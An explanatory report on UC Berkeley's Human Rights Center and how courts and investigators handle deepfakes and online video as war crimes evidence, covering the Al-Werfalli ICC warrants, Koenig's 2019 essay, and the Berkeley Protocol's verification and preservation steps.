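# UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center on Deepfakes and Synthetic Media as Evidence

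## The Center and the arrival of online video in war crimes cases, to 2018

The Human Rights Center is a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley, School of Law. Its staff and students document war crimes and other grave abuses, train investigators, and help courts handle evidence from the internet. Its work on online evidence led the Center to deepfakes, which are videos, images or audio recordings made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes are a type of synthetic media, which is any image, sound or video made wholly or partly with AI. A lawyer who wants judges to rely on a clip from Facebook has to persuade them that the events in it took place, and the spread of convincing fakes makes this harder.

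The Center dates from 1994, according to *Human Rights Center*, its profile in Idealist's directory of nonprofits. It was still small in 2015, when the Los Angeles Times article *UC Berkeley program on human rights, war crimes wins $1-million grant* reported eight to ten staff and funding of about $1.8 million a year, nearly all from donors. But its research had reached the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia and the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Eric Stover, the faculty director, was by then trying to bring Silicon Valley companies together with international prosecutors over the use of digital video and email.

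Alexa Koenig, a lawyer with a background in cyberlaw, has led most of the Center's digital work. She arrived as a graduate researcher and became executive director in 2012. Koenig told Parker, in *Interview with Alexa Koenig*, that this work began with a 2009 workshop on new technologies and human rights practice. By the mid-2010s lawyers around the world were calling her to ask how to download, store and authenticate videos that people sent them or that they found on YouTube. Nobody had clear answers. The Center responded first with its Investigations Lab and later with the Berkeley Protocol, a 2020 guide to online investigations that it issued with the UN Human Rights Office.

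Koenig is now co-faculty director and runs the lab, and Betsy Popken is executive director, according to their contributor pages at Just Security (*Alexa Koenig*) and Tech Policy Press (*Betsy Popken*). Lindsay Freeman, who once worked for the ICC's prosecutor, was the Center's director of technology, law and policy and led the drafting of the Protocol, according to Lawfare's *Lindsay Freeman*. She has since left for InterJust, where she is investigations director, according to Just Security's *Lindsay Freeman*.

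The lab opened in September 2016 in partnership with Amnesty International. GIJN's *Meet the Next Generation of Human Rights Investigators* describes its students' two main tasks: finding relevant material online and verifying it. To verify an item, investigators check its source, file and content before any court sees it. PBS News Hour filmed the work in February 2017, when the lab had more than 60 volunteers. One of them, Haley Willis, was trying to find where in Aleppo a video was shot. She noticed a white dome behind a building, reasoned that it would look like a circle from above, and searched prewar satellite images of the neighborhood for white circles until about two candidates remained. Partner organizations then did the final analysis. One partner, the Syrian Archive, had verified about 3,800 videos and had more than 30,000 waiting.

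Students verified footage of a shooting at the Manus Island detention center in Papua New Guinea after the provincial police commissioner denied that a shooting had taken place, GIJN reported. But authentic footage does not always prove what a prosecutor needs to prove. The journalist Ben Taub told PBS News Hour that a video of an exploding hospital does not show who ordered the attack, whereas a signed order would. Koenig added that judges often did not know how much weight to give to material from Facebook or Twitter.

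### Evidence from a distance

International prosecutors turned to online video largely because they could not get to the scene. The ICC has no police force, it often begins work years after the crimes, and the government may be hostile. Jay Aronson and Enrique Piracés, two technology advisers to the court, observed in ICC Forum's *The OTP and ICC Can Take Advantage of Open Source Evidence* in 2020 that its officials are therefore never the first to arrive. Independent researchers faced the same obstacle. Syria was too dangerous for Amnesty's staff, and the Democratic Republic of Congo refused them visas. Investigators had traditionally relied instead on survivors' testimony about events long past, which defense lawyers can attack and witnesses may withdraw under threat.

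Bystanders, victims and perpetrators were also filming. Much of what they posted counts as open source information, meaning information that any member of the public can lawfully get by observation, request or purchase. A public Facebook video qualifies, but a clip that a witness sends privately to an investigator does not. User-generated evidence, an overlapping category, is material that people record on their own devices and that lawyers later use in legal proceedings. The term comes from Hamilton's 2018 law review article *User-Generated Evidence*, which uses it more narrowly for footage that someone records to help bring wrongdoers to account. She had in mind smartphone apps that attach location data to a recording and compute its hash value, a short string that changes if the file changes.

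Hamilton's narrow definition fits awkwardly with her own leading example, an ICC arrest warrant of August 2017. She counted it as the first time an international criminal court had relied on user-generated footage from social media to support a criminal allegation. Yet there is little sign that whoever filmed those videos wanted anyone prosecuted, since the prosecutor's application described executions staged for the camera.

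### The Al-Werfalli warrants

Mahmoud Al-Werfalli was a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite unit that fought in Benghazi alongside General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army. The International Criminal Court's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) named him as responsible for the murder of 33 people in seven incidents, all shown in videos on social media.

| Incident | Video posted | Killed | Al-Werfalli's part |
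|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 3, 2016 | 1 | Shoots the victim |
| 2 | March 20, 2017 | 3 | Shoots the victims |
| 3 | May 7 and 8, 2017 | 1 | Shoots the victim |
| 4 | About May 22, 2017 | 2 | Signals others to fire |
| 5 | June 9, 2017 | 4 | Signals others to fire |
| 6 | June 19, 2017 | 2 | Signals others to fire |
| 7 | July 23, 2017 | 20 | Orders 19 killings, carries out one |

The warrant came unusually quickly. The prosecutor applied for it on August 1, nine days after the last video was posted, and the judges issued it two weeks later.

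In the Al-Werfalli warrant, the judges listed witness interviews, internal orders of the brigade, and reports by international and nongovernmental organizations alongside the videos. Bellingcat's *How a Werfalli Execution Site Was Geolocated* (2017) therefore overstates the case in calling it the court's first warrant based solely on social media evidence. The sources other than the videos established that an armed conflict was under way and that Al-Werfalli held command. For the killings, the warrant relies almost entirely on the footage, which let the judges distinguish the six people he allegedly shot from the 27 whose deaths he allegedly ordered. The footage also showed victims kneeling, many with their hands tied, which mattered because murder as a war crime requires victims who are civilians or are no longer able to fight. The judges also treated the posting of the videos as a reason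 to order an arrest, since a man whose executions were publicized in this way was unlikely to answer a summons.

Social media platforms often strip out metadata, the information in a file about when, where and how someone made it. An investigator then has to work out the time and place from what the video shows. Bellingcat's volunteers did this for the seventh incident after the warrant came out. The video shows mostly scrub and sand, with some unfinished buildings in view for less than a second. The volunteers matched the buildings to an abandoned housing project in the Ghanfuda district, followed a fence that was visible in an earlier video from the same area, and found a crossing of dirt tracks where the vegetation matched. Satellite images of July 11 and 14 show bare ground there. The image of July 17 shows about 15 dark spots where the bodies had lain, and Al-Werfalli reads out that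 date in the video. Bellingcat calls the spots "very likely" blood, which is an inference. Still, a forger would have had to make the video consistent with the terrain, the shadows and a commercial satellite's archived images.

The International Criminal Court's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018) followed a year later, for ten more killings. A double bombing outside a Benghazi mosque had killed at least 30 people on January 23, 2018. The next day, according to the warrant, Al-Werfalli lined up ten blindfolded men in front of the same mosque and shot each in the head. The judges explicitly addressed possible forgery, which they had not done in 2017. The prosecutor had submitted a report by an independent institute whose experts examined the video and found no trace of manipulation in the locations, weapons or people. A witness also confirmed the location.

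The video showed the killings, but no forensic test could establish who the gunman was. He appears mainly from behind, and the judges accepted that nobody could identify him by his face. To identify him, they relied on a statement by the Libyan National Army's spokesman that Al-Werfalli had admitted the killings, a letter apparently from Haftar, and a UN report. The judges also limited their finding on authenticity to "this stage of the proceedings." A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

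The case never reached that later stage. On March 24, 2021, reports spread online that unknown gunmen had killed Al-Werfalli in Benghazi. In the International Criminal Court's *Prosecution notification of the Death of Mahmoud Mustafa Busayf Al-Werfalli* (2022), the prosecutor asked the judges to withdraw both warrants, relying partly on Facebook posts that included a video of Al-Werfalli's mother and condolences from the army's spokesman. The judges accepted that he was dead and ended the case in June 2022, according to The Jordan Times' *ICC says Libya militia suspect dead, drops case* (2022). No defense lawyer had cross-examined an expert about the videos. Hamilton notes that user-generated footage also went untested in the one earlier case where the court used it, because the defendant, Ahmad Al Mahdi, pleaded guilty and agreed to its use.

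### How the court admits evidence

If there had been a trial, the court would probably have admitted the videos with little trouble. *Open Source Evidence and the International Criminal Court*, a 2019 essay by the Center's researchers Mehandru and Koenig, sets out the court's three-part test. The item must be relevant, meaning that it makes a disputed fact more or less probable. It must have probative value, which depends on how reliable it is and how far it could influence the decision on an issue. The judges also consider whether admitting it would prejudice the accused. Authentication, or showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is, is part of reliability. Metadata and a documented chain of custody are the preferred proof of authenticity, but the court also accepts other signs. In practice the judges admit most relevant material and decide later how much weight to give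 it.

The ICC's rules allow judges to "assess freely all evidence." Klamberg's commentary on those rules describes this as a compromise between common law and civil law. Common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, tend to exclude unreliable evidence at the outset, whereas civil law systems, such as those of France and Germany, generally admit everything and weigh it at the end. The ICC is closer to the civil law model.

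Screening evidence matters more where a jury decides the facts, because jurors are not professional fact-finders and usually give no reasons for their verdict. In a US federal trial, the judge therefore decides what the jury may see, and Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes authentication a separate requirement. The party offering a video must produce enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what that party claims. The standard is low, and jurors may still disbelieve the video, but the judge must rule on whether the party has met it. At the ICC, doubts about authenticity can simply lower the weight judges give a video, and a vague suspicion might do so even when nobody has identified a flaw.

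### Deepfakes and the two dangers

Deepfakes became widely known in the same year as the first warrant. Koenig (2019) recounts in *Half the Truth is Often a Great Lie* that the word combines "deep learning" and "fake," and that it became notorious in large part through a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who put actresses' faces into pornography.

The early method, the generative adversarial network, trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces an image, such as a face, and a discriminator judges whether it came from a collection of real photographs. The generator uses these judgments to adjust, and over many rounds its images come to resemble real photographs. Diffusion models took over much of the field in the early 2020s. In training, developers add random noise to real pictures until only static remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture,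 it starts from static and removes noise step by step, often guided by a written description. *Deepfakes in the Dock* (Vazquez Llorente, 2024), an article by a lawyer at the human rights and video organization WITNESS, says that adversarial networks excel at faces and expressions, while diffusion models are better at textures and surroundings. War crimes investigators therefore have to question the whole scene, including a bombed building or a stack of illegal munitions, as well as the gunman's identity.

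One danger is that a court accepts a fake video that frames an innocent person or invents an atrocity. The checks used in the Al-Werfalli case are a fair defense against this. A fabricated execution video would have to match the terrain and satellite record, and it would probably have no independent witnesses or admissions to support it.

The other danger is that people dismiss a real recording as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage this gives wrongdoers the "liar's dividend" in their article *Deep Fakes*, which circulated in draft in 2018. They argued that as the public learns more about deepfakes, a guilty person's claim that a genuine video is fake becomes more plausible, so warnings about fakes can help liars. The liar doesn't have to forge anything, and in a criminal trial the defense only has to raise a reasonable doubt.

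Vazquez Llorente considers this the larger threat, and Koenig told Parker in 2023 that it was the biggest political risk and, to some extent, the biggest practical one. In an early case in Gabon in late 2018, President Ali Bongo's office released a video partly to counter rumors about his health. The opposition dismissed it as a deepfake, and an attempted coup followed. Experts have not agreed on whether the video was a deepfake, though Vazquez Llorente thinks it probably was not.

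Video evidence could be denied without invoking AI. *LNA tells UN Human Rights Commission not to prejudge “unverified” execution videos* (Ash, 2017) reports that in July 2017 the Libyan National Army dismissed a UN call to suspend Al-Werfalli, referring to "the unverified video" and declaring its soldiers innocent until its own inquiry had finished. When footage of the seventh incident appeared days later, some social media users suggested that the army might have fabricated it, according to Middle East Eye's *Haftar facing calls to hand over Libyan 'execution chief'*. The army's doubts about whether the killings took place are hard to reconcile with a statement in March by its special forces' spokesman, who defended Al-Werfalli's actions as having taken place "within the battlefields."

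## The 2019 essay on deepfakes and international criminal law

Koenig published "Half the Truth is Often a Great Lie" in August 2019 in *AJIL Unbound*, the online companion to the *American Journal of International Law*. She opens with one of the videos of Al-Werfalli, in which he walks behind three kneeling men and shoots each of them. She then asks what would happen if someone had altered the videos so that he appeared to commit killings his opponents had carried out.

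Koenig thought this unlikely in Al-Werfalli's case. She was worried because deepfakes had arrived just as international lawyers were starting to rely on videos they found online. A successful fake could lead to the conviction of an innocent person, or damage trust in the law, journalism and human rights work. She notes that the key evidence in a case can be a photograph of two people smoking that ties a commander to a soldier at the front. Few people would think to question such a picture, so a forger could probably pass it off more easily than footage of an execution.

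She identifies three obstacles to detecting deepfakes. Few lawyers are trained to check images, which could be a first line of defense. Tools for making deepfakes are getting cheaper and their output more realistic, so more people can make convincing fakes. And public trust in facts, and in the people who report them, is falling as malicious actors spread lies that make headlines. She proposes legal, educational and technical remedies, and gives the most space to education.

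### Liability and detection software

The essay's legal remedy was to make people liable for creating or spreading harmful deepfakes. Koenig drew on the legal scholar Marc Jonathan Blitz, who argued that a lie should lose free speech protection when it is also a forgery, and that the law should distinguish fakes that harm people or property from those that do not. Under that distinction, a film studio could still recreate Princess Leia. Koenig found existing proposals too narrow. A British bill, for example, dealt with deepfakes only as a form of sexual abuse. She wanted countries to coordinate their responses and to design laws around the companies that control the internet's infrastructure.

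Liability would probably do little to protect a war crimes investigation from deepfakes. Chesney and Citron point out in *Deep Fakes* that victims often cannot trace an anonymous forger, and that a forger abroad may be beyond a court's reach. A militia that fabricates an atrocity video to incriminate its enemies would usually be both anonymous and abroad.

Koenig also describes two early detection tools from Gfycat, a site for sharing short clips. Maru looked for flaws in individual frames. Angora blocked out the face, the part a forger is most likely to have replaced, and searched the web for the rest of the picture. She adds a warning from Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, that no forensic technology is perfect and that determined forgers will design their fakes to defeat it. In the passage of *Deep Fakes* that Koenig cites, Farid goes further, saying that technology able to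 tell real from fake conclusively is decades away.

### Checking the source and the content

Koenig mainly advised lawyers to learn the verification methods that journalists already use. She thought law schools were badly unprepared to teach these skills, but that they were fairly easy to learn. Investigators should keep several explanations in mind from the start, since an execution video might be genuine, staged, altered, or from another war. They then check the source and the content.

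To check the source, investigators find out who supplied the video and whether that person could have filmed it. They ask whether they know the person and have relied on them before. If not, they look for signs that the person was in the right place, such as evidence that someone who claims to have filmed in a Liberian village has spent time in Liberia. They can also search several social networks for the same profile picture, phone number or username.

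Checking the content involves several steps:

1. **Metadata.** A forger can change the recorded date, so Koenig treats it only as a lead.
2. **Geolocation.** Matching landmarks to satellite images, as Bellingcat did for an Al-Werfalli video, can make up for missing metadata.
3. **Shadows.** The angle of the shadows indicates the time of day.
4. **Weather records.** Bright sunshine at 6 a.m. in Sweden in December would be suspicious.
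5. **Reverse image search.** A search for stills from the video may turn up the original footage that a forger altered.
6. **Other people's footage.** Investigators look for posts from the same place and time.

Koenig saw a long-term risk that groups would plant fakes that support one another while hiding their connection. She expected that evidence contradicting the fakes would often be available even then. Her "gold standard" was to confirm a video with documents, physical evidence and testimony.

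### Analysis: the checks against current generators

In 2019 a deepfake usually meant one person's face on another person's body. Current generators can also produce an entire scene, and the two kinds of fake fail different checks. The ratings below come from analyzing how generators and detectors work, not from experiments.

| Check | Face swapped into real footage | Fully generated scene |
|---|---|---|
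| Uploader's history and location | Useful if investigators can identify the uploader | Useful if investigators can identify the uploader |
| Metadata | Weak, because a forger can rewrite it | Weak, because a forger can invent it |
| Geolocation | Misses the fake, because the place is real | Useful, because the scene must match real terrain |
| Shadows and weather | Miss the fake if the claimed time is true | Useful against careless forgers |
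| Reverse image search | Strong if the original is online | Fails, because no original exists |
| Other people's footage | Strong if someone else filmed the gunman | Useful if the sources are independent |
| Documents, physical traces, testimony | Strong | Strong |
| Blinking and breathing | Weak | Weak |

Koenig's own example is a hard case for her method. If someone put Al-Werfalli's face on a gunman in genuine footage, the terrain, shadows and weather would still be right, because the killing happened there. Checking them can establish the place and time but not who fired. For that, an investigator would need the unaltered original, another recording, or a witness who knew the gunman. In 2018 the ICC's judges also needed evidence besides the video to identify the gunman.

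It is still difficult to generate a whole scene that is physically accurate. According to *CAM-VFD* (2026), a fake's appearance, motion and depth may each look plausible but contradict one another. The detection system in *WeVisForensics* (2026) examines shadows, reflections and lettering. Lettering often loses its shape or drifts as a generated clip plays, and investigators are well placed to notice this because they already study street signs to work out where a video comes from.

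Developers will probably reduce these flaws. Comparing shadows with the sun's known position should remain useful for longer, because a scene can be internally consistent and still show the sun in the wrong position for its claimed date and place. But a careful forger can look up the sun's position and the weather, or have the generator start from a real photograph of the site.

Footage from several angles is also weaker evidence than it was. *UniView* (2026) presents a model that takes one video and generates synchronized videos of the same scene from several fixed camera positions. *CP4D* (2026) describes a system that generates a scene in three dimensions and renders it consistently from many viewpoints. Although neither is a tool for forging evidence, one person could now produce three clips of an explosion from three angles, so investigators have to check the sources to show that different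 people filmed them. When perpetrators stage executions for their own camera, as in the Al-Werfalli case, there may also be no bystander footage at all.

Koenig's most outdated suggestion is that a careful observer might notice bodily cues such as eyes that stay open too long or an unnatural breathing rate. The blinking test came from computer scientist Siwei Lyu's research group, which realized in 2018 that deepfake programs had been trained on photographs that rarely showed closed eyes. A few weeks after the group posted a draft of its paper, it received anonymous emails linking to fakes that blinked more normally, according to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Detecting Fake Videos* (2018). In June 2019, two months before Koenig's essay appeared, Lyu wrote in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest deepfakes had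 adapted.

A test based on the pulse also proved unreliable. Blood flow slightly changes the color of skin, and researchers had assumed that deepfakes would lose this signal. For *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), a team in Berlin filmed 12 people, recorded some of their heartbeats with an electrocardiogram, and made deepfakes from the footage. The fakes had realistic heart rates, which carried over from the video that supplied the facial movements. The team found early signs that the pattern of blood flow across the face could still expose a fake, but analyzing it requires specialist software, whereas Koenig had hoped that careful observation might be enough.

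### Time and doubt

Koenig concluded that, "at least for now," journalists were in far more danger of being duped than international lawyers were. A reporter may have minutes to judge a video, while a lawyer usually has time for the full set of checks. Even in the fast-moving Al-Werfalli case, the prosecutor had days rather than minutes.

WITNESS had reached a similar view in June 2018, when it met with 30 technologists, researchers and journalists in partnership with First Draft, a misinformation project then based at Harvard. WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018) predicts that fast-moving media will suffer most and that courts will probably find ways to protect their cases, "at least in well-resourced jurisdictions." That qualification matters because poorer national courts may also have to try war crimes. In one scenario from the meeting, poorly resourced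 courts would increasingly reject video evidence because they could not be sure what was fake.

Extra time helps a lawyer avoid accepting a fake, but it may not do much to help persuade others that a real video is real. Koenig focuses on fakes that people believe. She mentions lost trust several times, but she never uses the term "liar's dividend" or considers a defendant who dismisses genuine footage as a deepfake. This is surprising because she borrows the phrase "truth decay and trust decay" from Chesney and Citron, who use it in *Deep Fakes* while discussing the liar's dividend.

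Koenig wanted lay people as well as professionals to learn how to cross-check what they see online, but warnings about fakes can make it easier for liars to dismiss real footage as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Teaching people how to confirm that a video is genuine carries less of this risk, and most of her checks can be used for this.

The participants in the 2018 meeting ranked the two dangers in the opposite order from Koenig. WITNESS recorded the view that "we should be more worried about the inability to show anything is real." The participants expected perpetrators to respond to incriminating footage by reflexively saying "That's a deepfake." They also observed that investigators had found it easier to prove a video fake than to prove one real.

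### The February 2019 expert meeting

Six months before Koenig's essay, WITNESS and George Washington University brought forensic researchers together with fact-checkers and open source investigators. Gregory and French's summary, *How do we work together to detect AI-manipulated media?*, does not list the participants, so it is unclear whether anyone from the Center attended.

Most of the misleading images that investigators encountered were genuine footage from another place or time that people had falsely described or lightly edited. A deepfake detector is little use against recycled footage, because the footage is real. Koenig's checks work well against it, since a reverse image search can find the earlier post and geolocation can show that the place is wrong. Participants at the 2018 meeting had called reverse image search the most powerful everyday tool, able to debunk a picture in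 30 seconds. But investigators could search only for still frames, and participants at both meetings wanted a way to search for whole videos.

In 2019, the researchers described MediFor, a US military research program that combined several kinds of checks into one score. It tested whether a file's pixels and compression were consistent, whether the scene obeyed the laws of physics, and whether it agreed with outside facts such as the weather that day. A forger would have to get all of these right. Koenig's method uses the same logic, but a person weighs the results. That person has an advantage over purely digital tests because social media platforms and messaging apps compress videos, which Gregory and French say reduces the opportunities for forensic analysis.

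Fake audio was harder to detect than fake video, and researchers had studied it less. Koenig mentions it only in a footnote, and much of her method does not apply to it because a recorded phone call has no shadows, weather or landmarks. To verify such a recording, an investigator would have to depend heavily on its source, phone records and testimony. A commander's recorded order could still be more useful to a prosecutor than footage of the attack. WITNESS has since received suspected audio fakes from Sudan, Nigeria, Venezuela, India and Mexico, according to Just Security.

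The participants also warned that a forgery does not have to be flawless, because doubt alone can discredit something. Publishing a correction can draw attention to a rumor that few people had seen. During Brazil's elections, the fact-checking coalition Comprova debunked about 300 items but published only about half of its findings for this reason. A prosecutor has less freedom to stay silent, because a court needs to know why it should trust a disputed video. Even an investigator who is convinced that the video is real therefore needs to record each check in a way that a skeptical judge can follow.

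## Standards for handling online evidence, 2020 to 2022

Koenig's 2019 essay explained how to check a video, but a lawyer also has to store the video safely and explain the checks to a court. The Center and the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) covered all of this in the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). Courts don't have to follow the guide, but there was no common standard for online investigations before it.

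### How the Protocol came about

Freeman, Koenig and Stover coordinated the drafting of the Berkeley Protocol. OSA Archivum's *The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is Launched* describes three years of research, workshops and consultations with over 150 experts, but the Protocol's foreword gives 150 as the number of consultations, not experts. A 2017 workshop in Bellagio, Italy, covered the use of open source information in investigations of grave crimes. Two more workshops followed in 2019, one at the University of Essex on ethics and one in The Hague on legal issues.

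The head of investigations in the ICC prosecutor's office sat on the editorial committee, and several of his colleagues attended the workshops. Koenig told Parker that she and Alison Cole, who advised on the Protocol, had helped set up the ICC's technology advisory board, which Koenig co-chaired.

The drafters modeled the document on two earlier UN guides, the Minnesota Protocol on suspicious deaths and the Istanbul Protocol on torture. They recommended no particular software because they wanted the document to outlast the tools of 2020. Koenig told Parker that each legal team therefore still has to write its own procedures, including which program to use to download a video.

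### What it says about fakes

The Protocol contains almost nothing specific about deepfakes. The word appears only in the credit for the cover image, a fake satellite picture that Ahmed Elgamal made with the AI platform Playform. The glossary has entries for artificial intelligence and machine learning but none for deepfakes or synthetic media.

The general warnings are brief. The drafters note that people can now "manipulate digital data with relative ease" and tell investigators to learn how online material can be distorted. A source's posting history may expose an attempt to deceive. Investigators may also want a forensic examination to establish whether someone has "digitally altered, manipulated or modified" a file. The drafters do not explain what the examination should look for or when a case needs one.

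This brevity has an advantage, because specific advice from 2020 would have become outdated quickly, as the blinking test did. But the forensic test is worded as if somebody had changed an original, and a fully generated video has no original. An examiner who looked only for signs of editing might find none and accept the video as authentic. Investigators now also have to ask whether a camera recorded the scene at all.

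### One video, from search to report

Suppose a 40-second video on a public Facebook page shows a man in uniform shooting a kneeling prisoner beside a gas station. According to the caption, this happened yesterday in a named town. The example is hypothetical, but the steps for handling the video come from the Protocol.

Before searching, the team works out who might try to trace or hack it, which platforms and languages local people use, and which groups rarely appear online. It writes down its objectives, keeps several hypotheses open, and logs the searches that lead it to the page. These steps don't prove anything about the shooting, but they help the team answer a later accusation that it looked only for evidence against one side. Knowing who owns a phone also helps the team interpret a lack of other footage. Where few people have smartphones, the lack of a second video is not very suspicious.

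The team then quickly assesses whether the video is relevant, plausibly reliable, safe to download and likely to disappear. Platforms often remove graphic footage, so the team should save the best available copy before it finishes checking the video. At this point the team knows only that the video is worth saving.

The Berkeley Protocol sets a minimum standard for collecting online material as court evidence: the web address, the page's HTML code, and a dated capture of the whole page. For a video, best practice is to also collect the file itself, any metadata, relevant comments and details about the uploader, a record of who collected the material and how, and a hash value. Together these are good evidence that the page carried the video when investigators visited, but they do not show who filmed it, or whether it was filmed at all or generated.

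A hash value shows only whether a file has changed since the team computed the hash. If a defense lawyer alleges that investigators added a badge to the gunman's uniform after downloading the video, matching hashes are strong evidence against this, provided that the team can prove when it computed the first one. If the lawyer alleges that the uploader made the video with AI, the hash does not help, because a deepfake has a hash too. A mismatch does not always mean tampering. If the person who filmed the shooting later hands over the original from their phone, its hash will probably differ from that of the Facebook copy, because platforms re-encode uploaded videos.

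To preserve the video, the team securely stores an unaltered copy, analyzes only duplicates, and logs everyone who handles the file. The guidelines include the usual advice from information technology experts to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one in a different place. These steps protect against the charge that someone changed the video after the team downloaded it, but they can't show whether it had already been altered.

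In its guidance on preservation, the Berkeley Protocol uses "authenticity" to mean the ability to show that an item has not changed since collection, and a footnote adds that lawyers use the word differently. The distinction matters for deepfakes because an archivist could truthfully call a well-preserved deepfake authentic, while a court that wanted a record of a real killing could not.

#### Verifying it

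The Protocol divides verification into analysis of the source, the file and the content. To analyze the source, the team looks for the earliest copy of the video, though it can never be sure it has found the first one, because people may have shared the video privately beforehand. If the earliest copy it finds is from an account that has posted from the town for three years, that supports the claim that the uploader was nearby, but someone else may have filmed the video. If the uploader is anonymous, the team may still be able to authenticate the video in other ways.

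A source's history can expose a fake that looks convincing. *Can't believe your eyes*, an article in *Counsel* by specialists in open source evidence, describes a 2014 video in which a Syrian boy seemed to rescue a girl under fire. A professional crew had filmed it in Malta. The account that first posted it had never posted anything similar, which was unusual because people who filmed the conflict in Syria tended to post frequently. A deepfake detector would have been little help because the footage came from a real camera.

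Technical analysis of the Facebook video may yield little. The platform has probably removed the original metadata, and what remains may describe only the re-encoded file. Surviving metadata can also mislead. Counsel describes a video with two creation dates, one of which only recorded when someone saved it to a computer. If a forensic examiner found a splice or traces of AI generation, that would be strong evidence against the video. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence in its favor, because compression can erase such traces.

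Content analysis uses much the same checks as those in Koenig's essay and has the same weakness. Matching the gas station to satellite images can establish the place, but real footage would still pass if a forger had put a new face on the gunman. The drafters warn investigators against identifying people by face or gait without a forensic expert.

They also separate a recording's authenticity from the truth of what people say in it. If the gunman says that a colonel ordered the killing, a genuine video proves that he said so, but he may be lying. Prosecutors distinguish "crime-based" evidence, which shows that a crime took place, from "linkage" evidence, which ties an accused person to it. This video could be good crime-based evidence but poor evidence against the colonel. Corroboration, such as a body with matching wounds, a witness or a written order, could strengthen both parts of the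 case.

#### Reporting it

The written report should describe the team's methods and data well enough for others to repeat the work. It should include anything that favors the accused and list any gaps, which here include the missing metadata and the unknown camera operator. Investigators may have to defend the report as witnesses. It gives the judge specific findings to weigh against an unsupported claim that the video is a deepfake, though it cannot make weak evidence strong. Koenig told Parker that the risk of deepfakes made this kind of multi-part verification more important.

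### When the expert is wrong

In *Cutting-Edge Evidence*, Koenig and Freeman (2022) argue that judges and jurors without technical training may accept an expert's conclusions without examining the evidence themselves. They see promise in open source methods but want courts to approach them with "healthy skepticism."

They recommend that investigators preserve material to forensic standards and record each step of their search and analysis, and that courts forbid experts to give opinions outside their training and established expertise. They also recommend that lawyers and judges question the underlying data and, wherever possible, compare digital evidence with physical evidence, testimony or other documents.

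In the invented case, a geolocation expert could testify that the gas station is the one in the satellite image. The same expert should not testify that the gunman's face is unaltered, because that requires a specialist in image forensics. This limit is easy to overlook when one confident witness presents the whole investigation.

Deepfake detectors make overreliance more tempting because they can reduce a hard question to a single score. Counsel warns that the detectors' accuracy depends on the material used to train them, and that they typically do worse on grainy footage and on content that is not in English. Both are common in war zones. The article also cites Riana Pfefferkorn's concern that jurors may come to discount any video that hasn't been checked with an impressive program. Under the Protocol, someone must be able to explain an automated process in court, and a detector's score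 alone would not meet that requirement.

There is some tension in Koenig and Freeman's position, because telling judges to question the data more closely will not be enough if they lack the training to recognize a bad expert. Corroboration is the more practical safeguard, since a judge who cannot assess a detection algorithm can still assess whether an independent witness describes the same killing.

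### The ICC's rules

Freeman also examined whether the court's own procedures were adequate. *How to Prepare the International Criminal Court for Our Digital Future* (Freeman and Vazquez Llorente, 2021) summarizes an article the two wrote for the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. The court's founding documents date from the 1990s, before YouTube and Facebook existed. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente think judges and prosecutors could solve many of the resulting problems by reinterpreting the rules rather than amending them, which is difficult.

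The summary refers to information that is vulnerable to alteration and to an environment full of "mis and disinformation," but it does not mention deepfakes specifically. Some of the proposals would still help with fakes. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente want the prosecutor to be able to ask internet companies to preserve user data even before a formal investigation opens. For the gas station video, such a request might save the account records that identify the uploader, which could otherwise be gone by the time anyone disputes the footage.

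Another, riskier proposal concerns the prosecutor's duty to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente want judges to read this duty narrowly, because an online search has no obvious end. Their concern about the workload is reasonable, since a single incident may produce millions of posts. But a narrower search could miss the unaltered original, which may be the best proof that a video is a face swap.

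Freeman and Vazquez Llorente also warned that guides such as the Berkeley Protocol would have little value unless everyone from first responders to judges received training. In *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, Quick (2026) argues that the ICC has since modernized the collection of evidence faster than its authentication.

### Links with WITNESS

WITNESS, which had been holding expert meetings on deepfakes since 2018, contributed to the Protocol through several staff members. Tanya Karanasios, its director of programs, sat on the editorial committee. Kelly Matheson, a lawyer who wrote its field guide to video evidence, sat on the advisory committee and attended the Bellagio workshop. Gabriela Ivens took part in the Essex workshop while she was a fellow there, and Yvonne Ng reviewed the text.

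The Protocol's pages on preservation repeatedly cite Ng's chapter in *Digital Witness* (2020), a textbook that Koenig edited with Sam Dubberley and Daragh Murray. The Protocol's explanation of crime-based and linkage evidence draws on Matheson's field guide.

WITNESS also co-hosted the online launch on December 1, 2020, with the Center, OHCHR and three institutions in the Nuremberg area. The event marked 75 years since prosecutors at Nuremberg first used film as evidence in an international trial. In her speech, printed in WITNESS's *Honoring the 75th Anniversary of Nuremberg* (2020), Matheson said that even damning footage would never remove the need for documents, physical evidence and testimony, which was much the same advice Koenig had given lawyers.

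These contributions concerned video evidence and archiving, and there is little sign that WITNESS's work on deepfakes shaped the Protocol. Sam Gregory, who co-wrote WITNESS's summary of the 2019 expert meeting on manipulated media, is not among the named contributors. Vazquez Llorente reviewed the Protocol while at eyeWitness to Atrocities and represented the International Federation for Human Rights when she wrote with Freeman in 2021. She joined WITNESS afterward.

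### Who can meet the standards

Strict standards could disadvantage the people with the most to report. A village group that saves a video of a massacre may have no secure server, forensic examiner or lawyer. If courts come to expect all three, they may give the group's evidence less weight than evidence from a wealthy organization or from a government that denies the massacre.

The Protocol accounts for part of this problem. It is meant for investigators with "varying mandates, investigative powers and resources," who are expected to adapt its methods to their situations. It suggests free software as an option for small organizations, but warns that the software may bring privacy risks and that opponents may challenge it in court. The minimum for collection also costs little, since anyone with a computer can save a web address, a page's code and a screenshot, and computing a hash is free.

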